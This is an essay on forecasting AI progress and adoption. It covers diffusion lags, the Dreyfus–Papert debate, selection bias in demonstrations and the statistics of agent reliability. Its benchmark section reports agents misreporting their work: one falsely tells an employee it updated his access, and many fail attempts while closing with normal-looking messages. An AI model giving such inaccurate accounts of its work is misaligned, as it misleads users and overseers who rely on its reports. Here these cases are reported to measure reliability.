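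In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) applied a similar method to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found a mean lag of 41 years. Averages for individual technologies ranged from 2 years for 4G mobile networks to 119 years for steam and motor ships. The internet took 6 years, personal computers 14, cars 39 and electricity 49.

All these figures measure when use began, which can be long before it became widespread. The internet reached the average country in six years, but Fink and colleagues' estimates imply that developing economies use it about 44% as intensively as advanced ones.

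Gross and colleagues measured something closer to wide use. They studied 13 technologies, mostly in early markets such as the United States for cars and Denmark for wind power, and counted the years from the first laboratory test until the number in use, or the installed capacity for power plants, reached 20% of its peak. The median was 32 years, with a range from 20 for LCD televisions to 69 for cars. The median time was 18 years both from invention to market and from market to wide use, so a product already on sale could easily be only halfway to wide use.

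These results depend on how "wide use" is defined. Cars took 69 years because Americans kept buying more of them for most of the twentieth century, which kept raising the peak. The figure surprised Gross and colleagues, given how quickly Americans adopted cars early in the century.

### Why factories took decades to electrify

The electric motor is the most closely studied example. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) explains why American factories were slow to adopt it. Central power stations opened in the 1880s, but electricity still supplied only slightly more than half of the power used in manufacturing in 1919, and nearly 80% ten years later.

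One cause was the price of electricity, which did not fall much until large regional utilities replaced small local plants after about 1914. The larger cause was that existing factories still worked. Their owners had built them around a steam engine or water wheel that turned long overhead shafts, with belts running down to the machines. Scrapping a working factory to save on power did not pay, so owners often added electric motors to turn sections of the old shafting.

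The big gains came when firms built new factories in the 1920s and gave each machine its own motor. Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with its machines arranged in the order of the work. Staff could also rewire one department without stopping the rest. Manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital had grown less than 1% a year for about three decades. It grew more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups.

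David and Wright also credit the labour market. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and hourly industrial wages rose 50 to 70% relative to prices within about a decade, so employers had a strong reason to reorganise work. Still, an engineer in 1900 could have proved that an electric motor could run a machine, and anyone who concluded from this that electric factories were about to take over would have been twenty years early.

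### AI as "normal technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate four stages, each with its own limits on speed: researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change to take advantage of them. Progress at one stage does not remove the limits on the others.

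A follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, predicts that "impacts will be slow and gradual even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". It does not forecast a stall in capabilities. How good a new model is therefore doesn't count for or against this view, which only data on adoption can test. In an early example of such data, slides that Narayanan prepared for a World Bank conference report that about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but only for 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

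*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that capability differs from reliability and that adoption is slow where safety is critical, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate how much AI will change.

A more direct reply is that software can be copied instantly, so an AI company can give a new model to all its users overnight, whereas a carmaker has to build every car. The follow-up essay itself gives an example. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, hardly anyone was using them. Then the company released GPT-5, which chose automatically when to use them, and their use rose dramatically without users having to learn anything new.

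Copying is only part of adoption, however. Every running copy needs chips and electricity. Factory owners could buy electric motors long before rebuilding their factories became profitable, so faster delivery of motors would not have saved them much time.

Another reply is that AI can help with its own adoption. An AI system might write the code that connects it to a firm's old software, or train the staff. The journalist Derek Thompson contrasts AI with cars, which changed the world but did not transform themselves into fighter jets. Scott Alexander, in his response to the original essay, treats the possibility of AI improving itself as a main point of disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the important bottlenecks lie outside the technology, so no improvement in its design can overcome them. They cite air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology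 even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

Their answer is convincing for air traffic control, where the delay comes mainly from institutions, but less so for ordinary office work, where much of the delay is technical work that AI can increasingly do. Electrification involved both kinds of delay. AI might have designed the new factory layouts sooner, but it would not have made the old factories wear out faster.

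The replies are even stronger for capability timelines. An AI company can be its own customer, as SpaceX was, and use its models to develop better ones even if the rest of the economy adopts nothing. Narayanan objects that AI increasingly has to learn from use in the world, so slow adoption also slows invention, and he gives self-driving as an example. This is plausible for driving, where rare events on real roads matter, but much less so for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check many of the answers.

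### How far the historical lags apply to AI

The studies leave out technologies that failed. Gross and colleagues deliberately chose commercial successes, and Fink and colleagues chose major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted. Both criteria exclude Concorde, which carried passengers faster than sound from 1976 to 2003 but never became common. If Gross and colleagues had added six technologies that never caught on to their 13 successes, the median would have risen from 32 years to 44. If they had added more failures than successes, there would have been no median, because more than half of the technologies would never have reached wide use. The published lags therefore apply to technologies that succeed, and a forecaster also has to estimate the chance of success.

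The choice of start date matters as much. Gross and colleagues count from invention and find that French nuclear power took 39 years. Elektor's *How Long Will It Take?* describes work by Benjamin Sovacool, who counts only the national switch to nuclear electricity, which took roughly a decade. It is one of ten energy transitions that he says took between 1 and 16 years. By contrast, the fastest single-sector transition found in *Historical energy transitions* took thirty years. In *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions*, Grubler, Wilson and Nemet (2016) attribute such contrasts to comparing transitions that researchers define and measure differently.

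Start dates also affect the evidence that adoption is speeding up. Fink and colleagues date solar power from a laboratory cell in 1954 and find a mean lag of 56 years. They date 4G from its commercial launch in Norway in 2009, after engineers had spent years developing it. Their only technologies from after 1990 are three generations of mobile network, all dated from launch, so the sharp fall in lags they find since 1990 partly results from the choice of start dates. The data also end in 2023, which limits the lags that recent technologies can have. A technology from 2009, for example, cannot have a lag of more than 14 years. The long decline in lags that Comin and Hobijn found is probably real, but its recent pace is uncertain.

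For AI, the estimate depends heavily on the start date. A 32-year lag would put wide use in 1988 if counted from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, and in 2049 if counted from 2017, when researchers published the design behind today's language models.

Comparing AI with other digital technologies suggests a lag of a few years, while comparing it with general-purpose technologies, the economists' term for inventions like electricity, suggests several decades. What adopters have to change is probably a better basis for comparison than what the technology is made of. Gross and colleagues found a median of 27 years for products that replaced an existing one and 35.5 for those that needed a new market, although they had only nine products to compare. People can open a chatbot on phones they already own, so they have to change little more than they did for 4G. An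 AI system that makes a bank's lending decisions needs new procedures, contracts and liability rules, so adopting it is more like electrifying a factory, even if it runs on the same model as the chatbot.

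## What a demonstration shows

Forecasts about AI often start from something a system has just done for the first time. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who worked on machine translation in the 1950s, coined the term "first-step fallacy" for a common mistake in this reasoning. According to Dreyfus, Bar-Hillel complained that researchers who got a computer to do something new tended to assume that only technical work remained. He thought going from not doing a task at all to doing it a little was a much smaller step than going from there to doing it well.

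In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) explains that Hubert Dreyfus objected to the belief that AI research moves along a continuum with AI at the end, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this belief to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

If Bar-Hillel is right, most of the work remains after a demonstration, and forecasters should expect a longer wait. But if the monkey is a fair comparison, more work of the same kind will never reach the goal, so the demonstration doesn't support any date.

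*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) quotes Bar-Hillel's account of machine translation research. In the first year, researchers solved so many problems so readily that a working system seemed close. But those were the simplest problems, and the few that remained were very hard. Over about ten years, five government agencies spent roughly $16 million on the research without getting a system that translated well. Early success can mislead in this way whenever researchers solve the easy parts first.

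### Simon's predictions of 1957

In November 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, gave a speech to American operations researchers. He had written it with the computer scientist Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). The speech made four predictions for the next ten years.

| Prediction for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer would be world chess champion | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
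| A computer would discover and prove an important new theorem | In 1996 or later, depending on the standard |
| A computer would write music that critics found to have considerable aesthetic value | No agreed date, because critics differ |
| Most theories in psychology would be computer programs or statements about programs | True only in part |

The date when a program first proved an important theorem depends on what counts as important. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s but little known outside the field. Someone who requires a more famous theorem would choose a later date.

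Whether the psychology prediction came true also depends on who judges it. Many psychologists came to describe the mind as a system that processes information, but few wrote their theories as programs. Simon might have judged the prediction more generously, since Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote him as regarding programs that simulate human thought as psychological theories in their own right.

Simon based his ten-year forecasts on a handful of working programs and the pace of research. In the extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), he warns that successful examples "are still very few". One program could tell the letter O from the letter A, and another found proofs of mathematical theorems. A computer at the University of Illinois composed music, one designed small electric motors, one played fair checkers, and several could play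 rudimentary chess.

Dreyfus traces how claims about chess programs grew faster than the programs improved. In 1956 a group at Los Alamos had a program that could beat a beginner on a six-by-six board. Two years later Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw announced that they had written "a program that plays chess", although they had not finished debugging it. In 1959 a philosopher told a symposium that machines were "already capable of a good game". In October 1960 Newell, Shaw and Simon's program lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. The program played chess in the sense that it made legal moves, but nobody had evidence that it played well.

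Four decades after the chess prediction, Rapaport asked Simon for its source in emails published as *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again. That view is reasonable if the predictions are read as claims about what computers would eventually do, but Simon also predicted in the speech that chess would take ten years, when it took forty.

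### Dreyfus's pessimism and Papert's reply

Dreyfus drew a different conclusion from the same programs. He divided intelligent activities into four areas and argued that digital computers could handle only two of them, roughly rote association and simple formal problems such as checkers. He thought computers could handle chess, Go and the harder kinds of theorem proving only to a small extent. He considered translating natural language, solving riddles and recognising distorted patterns out of reach, and his table lists "None" under "Kinds of Program" for these. He wrote that "the boundary is near" and that significant progress beyond it would need an entirely different sort of computer.

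Seymour Papert, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote a long and scornful reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). His main objection is that the failure of one method does not make a problem unsolvable. For example, Dreyfus had argued that a computer must settle the meaning of every word in a sentence before it can settle the meaning of any of them, which is circular. Papert answers that by this reasoning nobody could solve x + y = 101 and x − y = 99, because each unknown depends on the other.

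Papert also accuses Dreyfus of ignoring quantities. He argues that even if the early programs had reached the limits of their computers, a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do better. Dreyfus had contrasted the slow development of machines that read print with the progress of the moon project, and Papert replies that the moon project had about 10,000 times the research budget. He distinguishes absolute limits on what any finite machine can do from gaps in theory and shortages of money and talented people. Only an absolute limit would make an intelligent robot impossible, and he thinks the main obstacles are the shortages of money and people.

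Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no program could play "even amateur chess". Papert then arranged for him to play a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and Dreyfus lost. He protested that he had been describing the programs of the time, not making a prediction. But he had used their weakness as evidence that the boundary was near, so a strong program appearing so soon did count against him.

Some demonstrations make a system look worse than it is. Dreyfus noted that an MIT robot took minutes to pick up a block and concluded that the outlook for a robot that played ping-pong was "not very promising". According to Papert, the researchers had deliberately chosen a slow electronic eye because it was easier to program, and they cut the time tenfold while Dreyfus's article was in press. Papert makes a similar point about the Wright brothers, whose twelve-second flight didn't show one of their main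 advances, an aircraft unstable enough for the pilot to control.

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", had a milder answer. In the 1950s he proposed writing programs with common sense. Bar-Hillel, in a comment reprinted in *Foundations of scientific research (Foundations of Research Activities)* (2012), doubted that he had taken even the first step. Nearly thirty years later, in *Reply to Dreyfus's*, McCarthy (1986) agreed that the problem was still unsolved but wrote that "you need more than that fact to prove it unsolvable".

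Dreyfus died in 2017, before tools based on large language models became widely available (Martin and Williams, *What ChatGPT still can't do (but we might do with it)*). Computers now do much of what he thought they could not. Language models translate, hold conversations and solve riddles. Schuering and Schmid revisit his work in *What Can Computers Do Now?* and write that recent advances in AI "exceeded even optimistic prognoses". He expected little from computers in difficult mathematics, but they now prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. All of this runs on digital computers, so he was wrong about where their limits were.

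Dreyfus's criticism of the methods of 1965 has lasted better. Most of the programs he attacked applied explicit rules to separate facts, and decades of later work on such rules did not produce fluent translation. Language models instead learn from enormous numbers of examples. Dreyfus also quoted with approval Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who suggested a computer that would work naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". That is a fair description of a neural network, although today's networks are software on digital chips.

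So the monkey in the tree was a reasonable comparison for rule-based programs as a route to language, but a poor one for chess, since Deep Blue won largely by searching through possible moves, as the early programs had done. The difficulties of the 1960s did not show that either goal was out of reach.

### How makers select what to show

In mathematics, unlike most fields, a single success can be enough. If an AI system fails nineteen times and then finds a proof, a computer can check the proof, and the failures have only wasted time. A passenger in a self-driving car can't disregard the failed journeys. For most tasks, then, it matters how people chose the success they show the public.

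The maker of a system usually chooses what a demonstration shows. It can film many takes and release the best one, or pick a setting that suits the system, such as a small chessboard or, for an early self-driving car, a clear road in good weather. A person may be helping out of sight, as remote operators have done for some humanoid robots. The maker also rarely publishes a count of the failures. None of this has to be dishonest, because a company that wants to show what its robot can do has no reason to release failed takes.

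Human help can also drop out of a story as people retell it. In 1956, researchers worked by hand through geometry rules that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had proposed for a program no one had yet written. The rules led to an elegant proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. According to Papert, the story soon became that a computer had invented a new proof. A reviewer later credited the proof to a program by Herbert Gelernter and wrote that the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had missed it. Dreyfus found that the proof was usually attributed to Pappus, who lived around AD 300.

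### How much a video should change a viewer's mind

Bayes' rule lets us calculate how much this selection matters. It multiplies the prior odds that a claim is true by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a ready robot succeeds at a task 99% of the time and an unready one 20% of the time. A viewer initially thinks a new robot has a 10% chance of being ready, or odds of 1 to 9. The maker promises to film a single attempt and publish it whatever happens, and the robot succeeds. The likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.20, or 4.95, so the odds become 4.95 to 9. The viewer should now think there is about a 35% chance that the robot is ready.

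Now suppose the maker films 20 takes and publishes the best. An unready robot fails all 20 with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, so it produces a good video 98.8% of the time. A ready robot practically always does. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.01, so the same video should raise the viewer's probability that the robot is ready from 10% to just 10.1%.

Viewers rarely know how many takes there were. Someone who thinks a demonstration is equally likely to be a single take promised in advance or the best of 20 should raise their estimate from 10% to about 16%.

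The selected video is still good evidence that the robot can sometimes do the task. A robot that succeeded only once in a thousand attempts would have just a 2% chance of producing a good video in 20 takes. This conclusion depends on the number of takes, though, because the same robot would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 3,000 takes.

A run of unselected trials is much better evidence, even for distinguishing a very reliable robot from a fairly good one. If attempts are independent, a robot with a 99% success rate completes 50 in a row with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.6, while a robot with an 80% success rate does so with probability 0.8⁵⁰, or about 0.00001. The likelihood ratio is about 42,000, which would raise the viewer's probability that the robot is the more reliable one from 10% to more than 99.9%.

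Exactly one failure in 50 attempts is still about 1,700 times as likely from the 99% robot as from the 80% one, so an honest record with a failure in it is far better evidence than a flawless video. But 50 trials leave some uncertainty about reliability, since a robot with a 95% success rate would complete all 50 about 8% of the time.

These calculations assume that the trials resemble the work the system will do and that it does them without help. A demonstration is therefore most informative under the following conditions:

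- The system faces tasks it has not seen before. Mitchell describes how machine-learning systems can find shortcuts, which are statistical patterns that give the right answers on a test without the skill it is meant to measure. A new set of tasks makes old shortcuts less likely to work.
- The maker reports every trial, including those it abandoned, and fixes the number in advance so that it can't stop after a lucky run.
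- Outsiders choose the test. A maker that chooses its own can avoid the system's weaknesses, even without meaning to.
- The maker discloses all human help, including remote control, resets between attempts and hints.

### A demonstration that came before rapid progress

The ImageNet contest of 2012 met most of these conditions. Each year the organisers gave entrants more than a million labelled photographs to train their programs on, then scored the programs on new photographs whose labels they kept secret. A program made an error if the correct label was not among its five guesses. The winning error rate was 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011. In 2012 a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton reduced this to about 15%, while the best rival team's rate was 26%. The winning rate was below 4% by 2015 and just over 2% by 2017.

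The 2012 AlexNet result suggested that image recognition would improve rapidly, but not when people would rely on it at work. Geoffrey Hinton conflated the two in 2016 when he said that people should stop training radiologists.

People could trust the 15% figure because the contest was fair, but that doesn't explain why the error rate kept falling. The size of the jump was one clue, since the previous year's improvement had been about two percentage points. It probably mattered more that researchers had an obvious way to continue. Because the network learned what to look for from examples, they could improve it with more layers, more data and faster chips without designing new rules for each kind of object. This explanation benefits from hindsight, and a single success can't show how often similar results lead nowhere.

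The chess programs of the 1950s were much harder to improve in this way. Papert gives 30 as a plausible average number of legal moves in a chess position. A program that considered all of them would need about 30 times as much computation to look one move further ahead, so a computer a thousand times faster would have let it look only about two moves further.

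## The arithmetic of reliability

A system with a good record on short tasks can still fail at most long ones, because every extra step is another chance to go wrong. Suppose a task has n steps and the system has to get all of them right. If it gets each one right independently with probability p, its chance of completing the task is pⁿ. At 99% a step, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

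| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Each extra nine of per-step reliability lets a system handle tasks about ten times as long with the same overall success rate. As per-step reliability rises from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, the success rate on 100-step tasks rises from almost zero to 37% to 90%. A forecaster who watched only long tasks would therefore see no progress until quite late, and could mistake steady improvement on single steps for a sudden breakthrough.

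The formula assumes that a single error ruins the task, but people and machines often detect and correct their errors. Suppose a system with a 99% success rate per step detects nine out of ten of its errors and can redo those steps. Only about one step in a thousand then ends in a lasting error, which is equivalent to a 99.9% success rate per step, and the success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. Detecting errors doesn't help with steps that nobody can undo, such as a payment to the wrong account.

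The formula also assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that an error at one step doesn't make an error at the next more likely. (The constant-hazard model of AI agents, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, makes a similar assumption.) Imagine a system that handles 99% of tasks perfectly and gets every step of the other 1% wrong. Its average success rate per step is 99%, but it completes 99% of its 100-step tasks, not the 37% that the formula gives.

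Data on AI agents, language models that act through software tools, suggest that the simple formula pⁿ is too pessimistic for them. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 office tasks such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. Another language model played the customer, and a program compared the final state of the database with the correct one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 made about 10.4 tool calls per attempt and ran into about 1.7 tool errors. If those errors had occurred at random and each had made the attempt fail, the model would have completed about 16% of its attempts, but it completed 66.5%. Either it recovered from many of its errors or the errors clustered in the attempts that failed, and pⁿ is wrong in either case.

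Poor recovery was still the main cause of failure. On average across 14 models, about 80% of failed attempts involved a tool problem that the agent did not overcome. In one case, an employee with read-only access to an internal application asked for permission to make changes. The software returned an error because he already had some access. The agent then falsely told him that it had updated his access.

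### At least once or every time

Two measures help to separate what a system can do from what it does dependably. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If the system has a success rate of p on a task and its attempts are independent, then:

- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ
- pass^k = pᵏ

If a system succeeds on 70% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and a 17% chance of succeeding all five times (pass^5). Researchers use pass@k for tasks like writing code, where automatic tests can pick out the attempt that worked. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k for work like customer service, where every customer needs a correct answer.

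Putting an average success rate into these formulas gives the wrong results when tasks differ in difficulty. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on three-quarters of its tasks and 80% of the time on the rest. Its average success rate is 35%, which gives a pass@3 of 73% and a pass^3 of 4%. Calculating each measure separately for each kind of task, then averaging across all tasks, gives the correct values of 61% and 13%. Using the average success rate therefore overstates how much retries help and understates the chance of repeated success.

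When Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, it completed about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt. If attempts were independent, its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task, would be about 2%. They measured about 25%, because the model succeeded consistently on some tasks and rarely on others.

With few trials, raising the observed success rate to the fifth power overestimates pass^5 on average, because it magnifies lucky results more than unlucky ones. If a system succeeds in 15 of 20 attempts at a task, this method gives 0.75⁵, or 24%. Yao and colleagues instead take every possible group of five attempts from the 20 and calculate the share in which all five succeeded, which is 19%.

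Li and colleagues ran each model 20 times on every task. The table gives their results for four of the models.

| Model | Average success rate | Tasks completed at least once | Tasks completed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 401 (79%) | 241 (48%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 462 (91%) | 128 (25%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 360 (71%) | 231 (46%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 476 (94%) | 68 (13%) |

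OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, have nearly the same average. Kimi-K3 would look much better in a demonstration that showed the best of 20 takes. But GPT-6 Astra would be a much better choice for a firm that could not check the work, because it succeeded on every attempt at more than three times as many tasks. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of programming work, reports a similar gap for coding agents, whose scores fell two- to threefold between pass@3 and pass^3.

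In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over two years and found that gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability. Their reliability score covers whether an agent behaves the same way each time, copes with changed conditions and predicts when it is likely to fail. The score is meant to be independent of accuracy, so an agent that fails the same task every time counts as perfectly consistent on that task.

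The results from Li and colleagues suggest that consistency, at least, can improve quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 358 of the 507 tasks. GPT-6 Astra did so for only 129, although its average success rate was slightly lower. Part of the change was for the worse, since the number of tasks never completed rose from 67 to 147. This is only one benchmark, but it shows that a forecaster can't infer a trend in reliability from a trend in average scores.

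### What a flawless record shows

A system that has had no failures in n trials may still have a failure rate above zero. Under the statistical rule of three, the upper 95% confidence bound on that rate is about 3/n.

The rule follows from the same arithmetic as compounding errors. If the failure rate is f, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of f at which that chance is 5%, so (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) ≈ −3. For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so f ≈ 3/n.

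Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that nobody has seen, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. If 1,500 patients take a drug and none has a heart attack, the true rate of heart attacks it causes could still be as high as 1 in 500. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends also asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. The same question applies to AI agents because they can report success after a failure.

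By this rule, it takes about 300 flawless trials to show a success rate of 99%, about 3,000 to show 99.9% and about 30,000 to show 99.99%. A robot that completes 50 attempts in a row could still have a failure rate of 6%.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which is how far self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

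That is the best case, since a single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. If the cars' true death rate were 20% below that of human drivers, researchers would need about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of confirming that the cars were safer. If it were only 5% lower, they would need 215 billion. Less serious events are much easier to study because they are more common. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match that rate. Waymo's 270 million driverless miles are therefore more than enough to judge injuries, but they are barely the minimum needed to judge deaths.

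Self-driving cars could be safer than human drivers for years before anyone could prove it from data on deaths alone.

The calculation also assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes, as the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini points out (quoted in Jones, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). This is rarely true of software. Companies often update their cars' software, so no single version may ever drive 275 million miles. Strictly speaking, each update restarts the count. Restarting it seems too strict for a small change to a well-tested system, but reasonable for a new driving model or a move to snowy cities.

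Strigini agrees with the conclusion for cases in which accident-free miles are the only evidence. Kalra and Paddock recommend adding other evidence, such as simulations, tests of specific scenarios and pilot programmes, but warn that some uncertainty will remain when the cars go on sale. So for rare and serious failures, some evidence of readiness can come only from deployment, and forecasts of when a system will be ready and when people will know it is ready may differ by years.

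### The march of nines

Proving another nine of reliability takes ten times as many trials, but the engineering work needed to achieve it may not grow as fast. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told Dwarkesh Patel that progress in such fields is a "march of nines" in which "every single nine is the same amount of work". By that measure, a demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and the second, third, fourth and fifth each take as much work again.

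Karpathy had learned this from self-driving. A truck from Carnegie Mellon University was driving itself on roads in 1986. Around 2014, he took a Waymo ride in Palo Alto that he remembers as perfect, and he thought the technology was very close. He guessed that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there, and said more were still to come.

If a team does a constant amount of work each year, Karpathy's rule means the failure rate falls by the same factor each year. Two or three nines in five years is one nine every 1.7 to 2.5 years, so a system that works 90% of the time would need about 7 to 10 years to reach 99.999%. That is a long wait after a convincing demonstration, but the improvement is exponential, which is faster than engineers have usually measured.

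Engineers have been measuring how quickly equipment becomes more reliable during testing and repair since the 1960s. J. T. Duane, an engineer at General Electric, studied this process in equipment such as aircraft generators and a jet engine. In 1964 he reported that the failure rate fell along a straight line when plotted against total operating time on logarithmic scales. Larry Crow later turned this pattern into a statistical model for the US Army. In both versions, the failure rate is proportional to t^(−α), where t is the total operating time and α measures how quickly the team finds and removes faults. α is typically between about 0.3 and 0.5.

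Cutting the failure rate tenfold requires 100 times as much total operating time if α is 0.5, and about 2,000 times as much if α is 0.3. This is probably because engineers usually have to see a fault before they can fix it. They find the common faults early, but a fault that occurs once in a million hours may take about that long to appear.

Karpathy's rule and Duane's curve can both be right, because Karpathy is talking about work and Duane measured operating time. If α is 0.5, a team that gains a nine every two years has to increase its total operating time tenfold each year. A company can manage that for a while by adding cars, running simulations or giving its software to millions of users, but it becomes much harder once the product is common.

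Duane's curve is better supported, because Karpathy was generalising from his experience in one field and was unsure how many nines his team had gained. But Duane studied machines whose designers were fixing one fault at a time. Retraining an AI model can remove many faults at once, including some that nobody has noticed, and can also introduce new ones. A new model may therefore start a new curve instead of continuing the old one.

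Patel also objected that much of the work on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, which newer AI models already have. He suggested that taking these models into a new field might be more like taking a working robotaxi to a new city. Karpathy doubted this because he thought the models still had many gaps. He also said that the march of nines applies mainly where failure does serious harm. He included serious software, where one mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people, but not casual programming.

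### The break-even success rate

How many nines a user needs depends on how much harm a failure does. Suppose the system succeeds with probability p, each success gains the user V, and each failure loses them L. If the user relies on the system without checking its work, the average gain per task is pV − (1 − p)L. This is positive only when p is above L/(V + L).

If a success saves $10 and a failure costs $10, the system pays for itself at any success rate above 50%. If a failure costs $990, the break-even rate is 99%, and if it costs $9,990, the rate is 99.9%. So when failures cost much more than successes save, each tenfold increase in the cost of a failure adds about one nine to the break-even rate. The same model could be ready to draft product descriptions but two or three nines short of the reliability needed to approve insurance claims.

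The average cost of a failure can be hard to estimate because rare disasters may dominate it. Suppose 99% of failures cost $10 and 1% cost $100,000. The average failure then costs about $1,010, and a system that saves $10 per success has to work about 99% of the time to break even. Someone who had seen only the ordinary failures would put the break-even rate at 50%. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage in the other 1% could still have a good average score.

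Checking results can greatly lower the success rate a system needs to be worth using. Suppose a success is worth $50 and a failure costs $450, so that unchecked use breaks even at a 90% success rate. If a person can check each result for $5 and discard the bad ones before they do any harm, the average value per result is 50p − 5 dollars, where p is the success rate. The system is then worth using at any success rate above 10%.

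This works only if the check catches the failures. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent changed something in the database and then ended with a normal-looking closing message. A supervisor who read only the conversations would have missed most of these failures. Comparing the database with what it should contain would have caught them, but outside a benchmark nobody knows the correct contents in advance, and working them out may take as much effort as doing the task.

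### Tasks where one success is enough

When results are easy to check and failed attempts do no damage, a low success rate only raises the cost of each success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the user needs 1/p attempts on average. At $10 an attempt and a 1% success rate, a success takes an average of 100 attempts and costs about $1,000, which is little to pay for a result worth $1 million.

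A user who makes 100 attempts has only a 63% chance of at least one success, and it takes about 300 attempts to raise the chance to 95%. If an expert charges $50 to check each attempt, the cost of a success rises to $6,000. Doubling the success rate would cut that to $3,000, but automating the check at almost no cost would cut it to about $1,000.

Mathematics has some of the best automatic checks. In the programming language Lean, a computer verifies every step of a proof. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that he had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof was 17 million lines long, too long for anyone to check by reading. The next day,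 after several independent checks, the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

People still have to check that the statement a Lean proof establishes is the one they care about, but this is much less work than reading the proof. They don't have to trust Claude or know how many of its attempts failed.

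For the same reason, the proof is weak evidence about how dependable Claude would be at work that nobody can check. Seeing an agent mishandle a third of its refund requests would also have given little reason to conclude that it couldn't prove famous theorems.

Repeated attempts help only if the system has some chance of succeeding. Claude Opus 5 failed all 20 attempts at each of 106 office tasks. The reasoning behind the rule of three also applies to success rates, so the model's true success rate on any one of those tasks could be as high as 14%, in which case a few dozen more attempts would probably produce at least one success. But 20 failures are also consistent with a success rate of zero, in which case no number of attempts would be enough.

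Some harmful uses of AI also tolerate failed attempts, so a system can be dangerous long before it is reliable.

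## AI agents in laboratory tests

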